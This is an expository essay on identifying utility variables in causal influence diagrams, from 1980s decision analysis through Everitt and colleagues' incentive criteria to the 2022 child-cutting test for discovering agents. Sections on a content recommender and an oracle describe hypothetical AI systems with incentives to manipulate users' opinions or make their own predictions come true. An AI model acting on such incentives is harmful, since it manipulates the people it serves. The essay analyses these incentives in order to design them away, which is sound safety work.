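# How to identify utility variables in causal influence diagrams

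## Utility nodes as the modeller's choice: influence diagrams from the 1980s to 2003

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent variables, and its arrows represent causal relations and never form a cycle. The modeller sorts the variables into three types: decision variables, whose values an agent chooses; chance variables, whose values the agent does not choose; and utility variables, real-valued quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, lists uses in business, medicine, the design of AI systems and the study of deception.

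Moving the utility label to another variable can change what the model predicts the agent will do, yet modellers have mostly just stipulated where it goes. This is hardly a problem for a decision analyst, whose client can say what she wants. It becomes a problem when the modeller is studying an agent from outside. For example, a runner who trains every morning may want to be fit, or to win the prize that fit runners tend to win, or both, and her training looks the same in each case. Identifying her utility variables requires an experiment whose outcome depends on which of these is true.

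### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model gives the arrows their meaning. Each variable $V$ has a function $f^V$ that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from a background variable $\varepsilon^V$ that the modeller leaves unexplained:

$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \varepsilon^V).$$

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the background variables mutually independent and the only source of randomness, so the rest can be calculated once they have values.

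The runner's case needs three variables in a chain, $D \to X \to U$. $D$ is 1 if she trains and 0 if she rests, $X$ is 1 if she is fit on race day, and $U$ is 1 if she wins the prize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is fit with probability 0.8 if she trains and 0.3 if she rests, and that she wins with probability 0.6 if fit and 0.1 if not.

An intervention $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ replaces the function $f^X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that $X=x$. If half of all runners train, then about 73% of the runners observed to be fit have trained. If a drug instead makes all runners fit, whether or not they trained, only 50% of the fit runners have trained, because fitness no longer depends on training. The prize still depends on fitness, so each runner wins with probability 0.6.

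A soft intervention replaces $f^X$ with another function $g^X$, which may still depend on the parents of $X$. For example, a better coach might raise the chance of fitness after training from 0.8 to 0.9. In Fox's version, a soft intervention may also add or remove parents.

One more tool is necessary, a way of reading independence off the graph. Call any sequence of adjacent variables a path, whichever way its arrows point. A set of variables $\mathbf{Z}$ blocks a path if the path contains

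- a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$ whose middle variable $W$ is in $\mathbf{Z}$, or
- a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$ where neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ is in $\mathbf{Z}$.

If $\mathbf{Z}$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $\mathbf{Z}$ in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are d-connected, and they are dependent given $\mathbf{Z}$ in at least one such distribution.

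People often get colliders wrong. Two independent causes become dependent once you observe their common effect. Fox illustrates this with Judea Pearl's example of a sprinkler and rain, either of which is enough to wet a pavement. Suppose each occurs on half of all days, independently of the other. Before you see the pavement, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't change the probability of rain, which is 1/2. Seeing that the pavement is wet raises that probability to 2/3. It falls back to 1/2 if you then learn that the sprinkler was on, and rises to 1 if you learn that the sprinkler was off.

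### The value node

Ronald Howard and James Matheson presented the influence diagram in 1981 as a tool for decision analysis, before most of these causal methods existed. Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 conference paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, describes the version then in use. Squares represent decisions and ovals represent chance variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision maker will know the variable's value when she chooses. The analyst asks her to order the chance variables and to name the earlier variables and decisions on which each one depends. The diagram may also contain one utility node, drawn as a diamond, which specifies her utility for each combination of its parents' values.

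So the diamond, called a value node or utility node, represents the preferences of someone the analyst can ask. The node is optional in that definition.

Given the labels, the arithmetic is standard. A decision rule $\pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ fixes the probability of each choice $d$ given what the agent has observed, $\mathrm{pa}_D$. Adding a decision rule to the model turns the decision into an ordinary variable, and the whole graph then has a joint distribution $P_\pi$. The expected utility of the rule is

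$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] = \sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} \sum_{u} u \, P_\pi(U = u),$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ is the set of utility variables. An optimal rule is one that makes this sum as large as possible.

The formula does not determine which variables belong in $\mathbf{U}$. In the runner's case, three candidate answers fit the same arrows and probabilities.

| What she values | Expected utility of training | Expected utility of resting |
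|---|---|---|
| The prize, $U$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fitness, $X$ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Both, $X + U$ | 1.30 | 0.55 |

She trains in every row, so an observer who recorded her training, fitness and winnings for years would see the same frequencies in all three cases. Intervening with the drug doesn't distinguish the cases either, at least if she learns of it only after she has trained, because the fitness it gives her leads to a prize with probability 0.6 whatever she wants.

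Many definitions require that a utility node have no children, which might seem to settle the matter. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter's 1995 sequel to their earlier paper, includes this rule, as does the 2021 definition by Everitt and colleagues. Fox's 2024 definition sorts the variables into the three types without it. Under the rule, $X$ cannot be the utility node in $D \to X \to U$, because $U$ is its child.

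But this rule only constrains how the graph is drawn. A modeller who thinks that the runner cares about fitness for its own sake can add a new node $V$ that copies $X$, give $V$ the diamond, and turn $U$ into a chance variable. The new graph satisfies the rule, but the modeller has still chosen which variable is the utility. A variable with no children isn't necessarily a utility either, since many chance variables have none because the modeller stopped there.

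The number of utility nodes is also partly a matter of convenience. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) give each agent a set of utility nodes and add up their values. They describe this as only a way to split one utility function into parts.

### When the arrows are causal

An influence diagram in Howard and Matheson's sense need not be causal, because its arrows only have to represent the probabilities correctly. Heckerman and Shachter showed in 1994 that such a diagram can misrepresent causation in two opposite ways.

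Their example of a missing arrow is a bet on a fair coin. If the modeller leaves the coin out of the graph, the chance of winning is 1/2 whether one bets heads or tails, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet the bet still affects whether one wins, because whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses.

Their example of a surplus arrow is about health. In their model, smoking affects lung cancer, diet affects the heart, and a person's genes affect both. If the genes are left out, smoking becomes informative about the heart once one knows whether the person has cancer, because lung cancer is a collider between smoking and the genes. A correct influence diagram then needs an arrow from smoking to the state of the heart, even though smoking has no effect on the heart in this model.

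They call an influence diagram causal when each variable, given the values of its parents, takes the same value whatever the decision maker does. The coin diagram meets this condition only with its arrow added. The surplus arrow in the health diagram does not violate the condition, so a diagram that is causal in their sense may contain arrows that do not represent causes. Everitt and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment, which later work on utility variables needs.

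Neither condition constrains which nodes are labelled as utilities, so the runner's graph is causal whether she values fitness or money. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, the long journal version of the argument, Heckerman and Shachter leave utility nodes out of their examples and remark that they can illustrate their concepts without them.

In the journal version, Heckerman and Shachter also question Pearl's treatment of interventions. Pearl took as given the idea of an intervention that acts on a single variable, but they object that one needs causal knowledge to recognise such an intervention. Suppose you want to find out whether wealth makes a person happy, and you give him a large sum of money that he knows is stolen. For most people, this would change happiness directly as well as through wealth, so it is not a clean intervention on wealth. Heckerman and Shachter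 therefore require that an intervention on a variable affect everything else only through that variable. Experiments on an agent have to meet the same requirement. An experimenter who wants to know what the runner thinks of fitness, for example, cannot use a training camp that also bribes the race officials.

### Mechanisms become variables

So far, every intervention has acted from outside the graph on a variable's value or function. Heckerman and Shachter put the function itself into the graph. They built on a form of influence diagram that Howard had developed to calculate what information would be worth before a decision. This calculation makes no sense for a variable that the decision affects, since nobody can observe it beforehand. But one can learn something in advance about how the variable would respond to the decision, and Howard's form gives that response its own node. Heckerman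 and Shachter generalised the form because they wanted a graph that represents cause and effect accurately.

In their example, a physician may recommend a treatment ($r$), and the patient may or may not take it ($t$). The values of the mapping variable $t(r)$ are all the possible functions from recommendation to behaviour.

| Value of $t(r)$ | If the physician recommends it | If the physician advises against it |
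|---|---|---|
| Complier | takes it | does not |
| Defier | does not | takes it |
| Always taker | takes it | takes it |
| Never taker | does not | does not |

Now $r$ and $t(r)$ together determine whether the patient takes the treatment, and the only uncertainty is about $t(r)$, which the physician's choice cannot affect. This approach requires estimating more probabilities (three here, against two without the mapping variable), and the number grows quickly because a variable with $c$ values that depends on something with $a$ values has up to $c^a$ possible mappings. Heckerman and Shachter call a mapping variable from a variable's causes a causal mechanism, and they show that it has the same role as the background variable $\varepsilon$ in Pearl's models.

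In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid took a related step by using influence diagrams in which a variable has a parameter node as an extra parent. This node's value is the parameter of the variable's conditional distribution. Everitt and colleagues also credit him with the hybrid of influence diagram and structural causal model that they use.

Mapping variables and parameter nodes serve different purposes. The runner's mapping variable describes how her own fitness responds to training, for example whether she gets fit only if she trains or gets fit regardless. The parameter node for fitness holds the pair of probabilities (0.8, 0.3), and hiring the better coach changes it to (0.9, 0.3). A soft intervention on $X$ thus becomes an ordinary change in the value of another variable. The runner can know that value before she decides whether to train, so we can ask whether her decision rule depends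 on it.

### s-reachability

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch reached much the same question from game theory. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003), the journal article that followed their 2001 paper, they extended influence diagrams to several agents and looked for ways to break a large game into small pieces. To do this, they needed to know when one decision can be settled without knowing the decision rule for another.

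In the 2001 paper's example, Alice wants a view of the ocean, which a tree belonging to her neighbour Bob blocks. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. To decide whether poisoning is worthwhile, Alice needs to know how Bob reacts to a sick tree. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's decision rule, because he sees the state of the tree, and given that state the poison makes no further difference to whether the tree dies. Koller and Milch say that Alice's decision strategically relies on Bob's, but not vice versa. Formally, $D$ relies on $D'$ if changing only the decision rule at $D'$ can make an optimal rule for $D$ suboptimal.

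They then give a test that uses only the graph, s-reachability. They stated it for pairs of decisions. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, extended it to chance and utility variables, under the name r-reachability. For any variable $V$ other than $D$ the recipe is this:

1. Add a new parent $\tilde V$ to $V$. Its values are the possible conditional distributions of $V$ (for a decision, the possible decision rules), so it does the job of Dawid's parameter node.
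2. Take the agent's utility variables that are descendants of $D$, and call this set $\mathbf{U}^D$. Utilities that $D$ cannot affect have no bearing on the choice.
3. Check whether $\tilde V$ is d-connected to $\mathbf{U}^D$ given $D$ and the parents of $D$.

In symbols, $V$ passes if

$$\tilde V \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}_D.$$

We condition on $D$ and its parents because the agent evaluates each option given what she has observed. If the distribution of her utility under each option, given those observations, does not depend on $\tilde V$, neither does her best choice.

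Koller and Milch proved that the test is sound, meaning that if a decision fails it, that decision's rule never matters to $D$. They also proved a limited form of completeness. If a decision passes, some assignment of probabilities and utilities to that graph makes its rule matter to $D$, but the assignment actually in use may not. Hammond and colleagues state both results for the extended test. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of relevance to decide which mechanisms have arrows into which decision rules in mechanised causal models, which are graphs that contain both the variables and their mechanisms.

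If the prize is the runner's only utility, both fitness ($X$) and the prize ($U$) pass the test. She observes nothing before deciding, so the conditioning set is just $D$. Adding the new parent to fitness gives the path $\tilde X \to X \to U$, which is open because its middle variable is not in the conditioning set. For the prize, the path is the single arrow $\tilde U \to U$, which is open because it has no middle variable to block it.

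(The 2001 wording would have given a different answer for $U$. There the path has to end at a parent of the utility node, and $\tilde U \to U \leftarrow X$ runs into a collider. Koller and Milch were testing decisions, which are never utility nodes, so the point did not arise for them. Fox's statement of the criterion ends the path at the utilities themselves.)

As the graph indicates, the runner's decision rule responds to both the mechanism of fitness and the mechanism of the prize. Suppose she learns that her training plan is so harsh that it wears people out, and the chances of fitness are swapped, to 0.3 if she trains and 0.8 if she rests. She would then win the prize with probability 0.50 if she rests and 0.25 if she trains, so she rests. Suppose instead that the original plan stands, but the organisers announce a handicap so severe that fit runners win with probability 0.1 and unfit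 ones with probability 0.6. She would then win with probability 0.45 if she rests and 0.20 if she trains, so she rests again.

The two experiments only partly reveal what the runner values. Her response to the handicap shows that the prize matters to her, because she would have trained as before if she valued fitness alone. The graph implies the same, since the collider at $U$ blocks the path from $\tilde U$ when the utility label is on $X$. Her response to the harsh training plan doesn't show whether she values fitness for itself or only as a way to win, because she would respond the same way in either case. A runner who valued both, with the prize worth ten times as much to her as fitness, would also switch to resting in both experiments.

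In general, a variable can meet the criterion either by being a utility or by lying on a path to one. And since $\mathbf{U}^D$ appears in the criterion, anyone who applies it on paper must already have drawn the utility nodes in the graph. The criterion doesn't provide an experiment on $X$ that would still change the runner's behaviour if she valued fitness in itself, but not if she cared only about the prize.

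## Effects on expected utility, 2019–2021: why they do not single out utility variables

Changing one variable at a time to see whether an agent's expected utility changes doesn't identify its utility variables, because a variable that merely leads to a utility has the same kind of effect as the utility. If a runner cares about a prize, for example, anything that improves her chance of winning it makes her better off. Between 2019 and 2021, Tom Everitt of the AI company DeepMind and several co-authors worked out which variables affect expected utility in this way and how to recognise them from the graph. They wanted to predict what an agent with a known objective would try to influence, and their results don't identify the objective.

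### Value of control

Decision analysts have long asked how much better a decision maker could do if she could also set some variable $X$. Shachter and Heckerman imagined a wizard who controls the variable for a fee. The value of control is the most she should be willing to pay him.

Everitt and colleagues define it with soft interventions on any variable $X$ other than the decision. They compare the best the agent can do by choosing only her policy with the best she can do by choosing a new function $g^X$ for $X$ as well. Control of $X$ is worth something to her when the second figure is higher:

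$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] > \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility variables, and $\mathcal{U}_{g^X}$ is the same sum after $g^X$ has replaced $f^X$.

With the runner's numbers from the previous section, the highest expected utilities she can reach are these:

| What she values | No extra control | Control of fitness | Control of the prize |
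|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, $U$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Fitness, $X$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both, $X + U$ | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

Control of fitness helps her in every row, so we can't tell from its positive value whether she values fitness for itself. Control of the prize is worthless only if she values fitness alone.

The sizes of the gains do carry more information. Control of fitness is worth a fifth as much as control of the prize in the first row, and three fifths as much in the third. Someone who knew all the probabilities and the runner's honest valuation of each service could work out how much weight she puts on fitness. But an observer who sees only her training doesn't have those figures, and the graphical results below concern only whether a gain is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strengths of incentives.

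Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had called the same inequality an intervention incentive in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). They asked when the graph permits such an incentive, that is, when at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities to the graph makes the inequality true.

### Useless observations

Their running example is a machine learning system that recommends a calorie intake to a user, with the user's fitness as its only utility. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. It observes a step count, which depends on the activity and on the fitness tracker's firmware. It also observes an estimated walking distance, which is the step count multiplied by, say, 0.8 metres.

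The system would gain from controlling fitness or physical activity. It would also gain from better firmware, because a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation. It would gain nothing from a better distance estimate, since it already sees the step count. But the distance estimate is an ancestor of fitness in the graph, through the recommendation. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that the only earlier graphical test for value of control, from 1986, required only that a variable be an ancestor of a utility, so that test can't exclude the distance estimate.

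To exclude it, one has to remove the arrows from observations that the agent can ignore. An observation $O$ is nonrequisite if

$$O \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}_D \setminus \{O\},$$

that is, if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. (The condition resembles s-reachability, with an observation in place of the added parent.) The 2019 procedure for finding these observations amounts to a search through the graph:

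1. Mark the decision and everything the agent observes.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to the utilities it can affect.
3. Trace paths back from those utilities, against the arrows. A path going backward may turn forward only at an unmarked variable, and a path going forward may turn backward only at a marked one. No path may go straight through a marked variable.
4. Remove the arrow into the decision from every observation that no path has reached.

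In the tracker example, the search goes forward from the recommendation to fitness, back to physical activity, and forward again to the step count, so the step count stays. Because the step count is marked, the path can't continue to the distance estimate and can only turn back to the firmware. No other path reaches the distance estimate, so its arrow into the recommendation is removed. The 2021 paper calls this reduced graph the minimal reduction.

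Everitt and colleagues prove in their 2021 appendix that if d-separation makes each of two observations irrelevant given the other, it also makes the pair irrelevant, so the graphical test can safely remove both. This matters when an agent sees two identical copies of a useful reading, because each copy is useless given the other, but losing both would lower the agent's expected utility. The graphical test would keep both copies. For example, two direct readings of physical activity would each have an open path to fitness through the activity itself.

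A graph admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from $X$ to a utility variable. The path may have length zero, so every utility variable meets this criterion.

The step count also passes, which shows why the definition allows soft interventions. Fixing the count at 10,000 would remove its information about the user, whereas a function that makes it track the user's activity more closely would improve the recommendation.

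### The proof in both directions

Suppose the reduced graph has no directed path from $X$ to a utility, and let the agent replace the function of $X$ with any $g^X$. The altered model is still a decision problem on the same graph, so it has an optimal policy $\tilde\pi$ that ignores all nonrequisite observations. We can construct one by taking any optimal policy, choosing a set of values for the nonrequisite observations that has positive probability, and always acting as if those values had been observed.

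While the agent follows $\tilde\pi$, the removed arrows have no effect, so $X$ affects no utility. Restoring the original function of $X$ therefore leaves expected utility unchanged:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}].$$

Since $g^X$ was arbitrary, no control of $X$ can help.

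For the other direction, suppose there is such a path. We need only one model on the graph in which control helps. If the path avoids the decision, make every variable binary and let $X$ be 0 by default. Let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix everything else at 0. Total utility is then 0 whatever the agent decides. Setting $X$ to 1 sends a 1 along the path and raises total utility to 1. (In the 2019 version $X$ is a fair coin, so control raises expected utility from 1/2 to 1.)

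Copying doesn't work if the path goes through the decision, because the agent chooses the decision rule. If the utility copied the decision, the agent could choose 1 whatever the value of $X$. So the proof makes $X$ control the quality of the agent's information. In the simplest case, a fair coin $S$ lands on $-1$ or $1$, the utility is $D \cdot S$, and the agent observes $W = X \cdot S$. If $X = 0$, then $W$ is always 0, so the agent can only guess, and its expected utility is 0. If $X = 1$, then $W = S$, so the agent can choose $D = W$ and get a utility of 1 every time.

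In larger graphs, the observation may be connected to the utility only through a series of colliders. The construction then uses several independent coins $S_0, \dots, S_m$. With $X = 1$, the observation $W$ reports $S_0$, the utility is $D \cdot S_m$, and the other observations report only whether neighbouring coins match, $O_i = S_{i-1} S_i$. The agent can still recover the last coin by multiplying everything it sees:

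$$W \cdot O_1 \cdots O_m = S_0 \, (S_0 S_1)(S_1 S_2) \cdots (S_{m-1} S_m) = S_m,$$

because each earlier coin appears twice and its square is 1.

### Instrumental control incentives

A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot change it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues raised this objection to the 2019 definition in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). Under that definition, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could do nothing to cause it. Similarly, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online would benefit if she could control her students' health, since healthy students attend more, but her decision can't make them healthy.

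They therefore proposed a narrower concept, which the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive. It depends on how much of the agent's utility comes from the effect of its decision on $X$. To isolate that effect, one needs a nested counterfactual, written $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$:

1. Fix the background variables.
2. Run the model with the decision set to an alternative $d$, and record the value that $X$ takes, $X_d$.
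3. Run the model again with the same background variables and the agent's actual policy, but force $X$ to take the recorded value. The total utility in this second run is $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$.

Everitt and colleagues use a small example model in which a system shows a user political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions both affect clicks, which are the utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that political posts polarise the user with probability 0.7 and apolitical posts with probability 0.2. A polarised user clicks on political posts with probability 0.9, and any other user with probability 0.4. Every user clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.45.

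Political posts are then optimal, with a click probability of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. In the nested counterfactual, the system still shows political posts, but the user has the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. The click probability falls to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50$, so the system gains 0.25 from its influence on the user's opinions.

The general definition asks only whether there is a difference. An agent that has observed $\mathrm{pa}_D$ has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is an alternative decision $d$ such that

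$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

Mere side effects don't count, because if every optimal policy changes $X$ but $X$ affects no utility variable, forcing $X$ to another value does not change expected utility.

A graph admits such an incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility. The proof is simpler than the one for value of control. If $D$ can't affect $X$, then $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had anyway. If $X$ can't affect a utility, changing its value doesn't change expected utility. If there is such a path, suppose every variable on it after $D$ copies its predecessor and all other variables are fixed at 0. The only optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but giving $X$ the value it would have had under $d = 0$ reduces the utility to 0.

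Reducing the graph makes no difference here, because it removes only arrows into the decision, and no directed path that starts from the decision can contain one. So in a graph with one decision, the variables that admit an instrumental control incentive are the decision itself and any of its descendants that admit positive value of control.

The two concepts can still give different results in a particular model. In the copying model just described, the agent already gets the maximum utility of 1, so it would gain nothing from controlling $X$ or even $U$. Yet it has an instrumental control incentive on both, because its utility would be lower if its decision had affected them differently. Similarly, a runner who is certain to win if she trains would gain nothing from controlling the prize, even if the prize is her only reason to train. This is a reason to consider both increases and decreases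 in expected utility when identifying utility variables.

### The content recommender

The larger example in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. It chooses the posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and the user's clicks depend on the influenced opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user but don't want the system to manipulate the user into clicking more predictably.

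No observation is nonrequisite, so the reduced graph is the same as the original. The criteria then give:

| Variable | Admits positive value of control | Admits an instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions | yes | no |
| Influenced user opinions | yes | yes |
| Clicks | yes | yes |

The system would benefit from a better model or different original opinions, but its choice of posts can't change either. That choice can change the influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

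Their remedy is to change the utility from actual clicks to the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The influenced opinions then no longer lie on a path to the utility, so the incentive to manipulate them disappears. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the system still has a reason to choose posts the user likes. This works only if the model predicts the clicks of the user as they were before seeing the posts. If the predictions reflect how earlier posts changed the user's opinions, those opinions affect the utility again, through the predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

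### Mediators pass the tests too

Suppose an outsider doesn't know what the recommender is for. Its owner may want only clicks, or may also want a polarised public for its own sake. Influenced opinions and clicks pass both tests in either case. Likewise, the runner's choice to train affects her expected utility through her fitness whether she values fitness, the prize or both.

Failing a test is more informative than passing it. Take a utility variable $U$ without children, as the 2021 definition requires. Forcing it to the value it would have had under $d$ changes nothing else, so

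$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{U_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

The left side is the test for an instrumental control incentive on $U$, and the right side is the effect of the decision on the expected value of $U$. Hence, if the agent's decision changes the expected value of something she values in itself, that variable must pass the test. We can rule out as a utility any variable that fails the test even though the decision changes its expected value. The argument doesn't cover variables the agent can't influence. If the runner also cares about her cousin's health, and her training has no effect on it, the cousin's health fails the test even though it is a utility.

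Watching the agent follow different policies isn't enough even to find out which variables are mediators. Suppose that training always made the runner fit and resting never did. Then a graph in which training leads to fitness and fitness leads to the prize would fit the same data under every policy as one in which training leads to fitness and the prize separately. She has a reason to control fitness only in the first graph. Telling the two graphs apart requires intervening on fitness itself. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of graphs to show that Heckerman and Shachter's weaker notion of a causal influence diagram, which allows both, isn't enough for incentive analysis.

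### The definitions presuppose the labels

Like s-reachability, both definitions and their graphical criteria need the utility labels as an input, because $\mathcal{U}$ is a sum over the labelled variables and the paths have to end at one of them. Using these definitions or criteria to find the labels would therefore be circular.

Everitt and colleagues ran into this limitation in 2019, when they applied their method to discrimination. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to fill each department to the right size, while the other uses department choice as a covert proxy for gender, to skew the student population. Gender affects admission by the same causal route in both, but only the second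 university may have an incentive to learn an applicant's gender. Applying the analysis therefore requires knowing each university's objective, which they concede an outsider may be unable to find out. They reply that people who train a machine learning system do know what objective it is optimising, but this doesn't help anyone studying an agent from outside.

One can avoid the circularity by treating each labelling as a hypothesis and comparing its predictions with what the agent does. But the list of incentives is the same whether the runner wants only the prize or both the prize and fitness.

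Another example from the 2019 paper comes close to separating two hypotheses of this kind. A question-answering system gets a reward if its answer is correct. People read the answer and act on it, so the system has a reason to make its answers come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that happens only because investors believe the prediction. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later checks it and sets the reward.

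When the coin lands heads, the state of the world no longer affects the reward, so a system whose only goal is reward has nothing to gain from causing a bankruptcy. A system whose goal is the bankruptcy itself would still have a reason to predict one, because people might read the prediction and act on it. Cutting the arrow from the world to the reward therefore separates two goals that are hard to tell apart while the arrow is in place. The child-cutting test of 2022 relies on cuts of this kind.

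## The child-cutting test of 2022

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure for finding utility variables. To test whether an agent values a variable for its own sake, one first makes everything downstream independent of it, then changes how the variable itself comes about and checks whether the agent's decision rule changes. For example, awarding a race's prize by lottery makes the prize independent of the runners' fitness. A runner who cared only about the prize would then have no reason to train, but one who cared about being fit still would, and she would switch to resting if she learned that her training plan wears people out.

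Kenton and colleagues' larger aim was to recognise agents. On their account, an agent is a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may reduce the flow of water as well as a plug would, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, treats a system as an agent if describing its objective is an efficient way to compress a description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because there is so little behaviour to compress. The runner's training record is limited as evidence of what she wants for the same reason, since it shows only what she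 actually did. Kenton and colleagues published a journal version of their paper in 2023.

### Mechanised causal models

The test needs a graph in which a decision rule can respond to the way the world works. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed one for games with several agents. Each original variable, called an object-level variable, gets an extra parent called a mechanism variable, which holds its conditional distribution or decision rule. Tests for s-reachability use the same kind of parent. The graph also has arrows from mechanisms into decision rules, because agents choose their rules in view of how the game works. In the paper's example of a worker and a firm's hiring system, both may choose their rules based on how common hard-working people are.

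Hammond and colleagues start from a game whose decisions and utilities already have labels. Kenton and colleagues drop the labels, so that an experiment can supply them. Their mechanised causal model is a structural causal model with equally many object-level and mechanism variables. Each object-level variable $V$ has exactly one mechanism parent, $\tilde V$, which specifies how $V$ depends on its object-level parents. The arrows then come in three kinds:

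- object-level arrows, such as $X \to U$
- arrows from a mechanism to its own variable, such as $\tilde X \to X$
- mechanism arrows, such as $\tilde X \to \tilde D$.

The object-level arrows cannot form a cycle, but the mechanism arrows can, for example when each of two players adapts her strategy to the other's.

Arrows between mechanisms are unusual in causal modelling because modellers commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, the physical law that relates temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption, as *Agency from a causal perspective* illustrates with Mr Jones, who waters his grass with a sprinkler. If someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, Mr Jones might water it less, so there is an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his watering policy.

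Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left ($D=0$) or right ($D=1$). The floor is icy, so its new position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility $U$ of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

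The object-level graph is $D \to X \to U$, the same as the runner's. The mechanism $\tilde X$ holds $p$, $\tilde U$ holds $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a shorter account by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues for DeepMind's website, calls these the iciness, the cheese distribution and the policy.

If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese either by reaching the right square when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. The expected utilities are therefore

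$$\mathrm{EU}(D{=}1) = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \mathrm{EU}(D{=}0) = (1-p)q + p(1-q),$$

and the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{EU}(D{=}1) - \mathrm{EU}(D{=}0) = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, going right is worth 0.70 and going left 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the two values swap and the mouse goes left. It also goes left if $q$ stays at 0.9 but the ice gets slippery enough that $p = 0.25$, because a mouse that usually slips to the opposite side should head away from where the cheese probably is.

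The mouse's decision rule thus responds to both mechanisms, and the graph has arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. So far the analysis gives the same result as s-reachability. Position and cheese both matter to the mouse, but nothing yet shows that it wants the cheese rather than the position.

### Changes the agent can adapt to

The mouse can respond to a change in $p$ or $q$ only if it learns of the change. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents settle their policies from those made afterwards. Agents can adapt only to the first kind. In a mechanised model, interventions on mechanism variables are of the first kind and interventions on object-level variables are of the second. The drug that made runners fit after they had trained was an object-level intervention, so it gave an observer no evidence of what they wanted.

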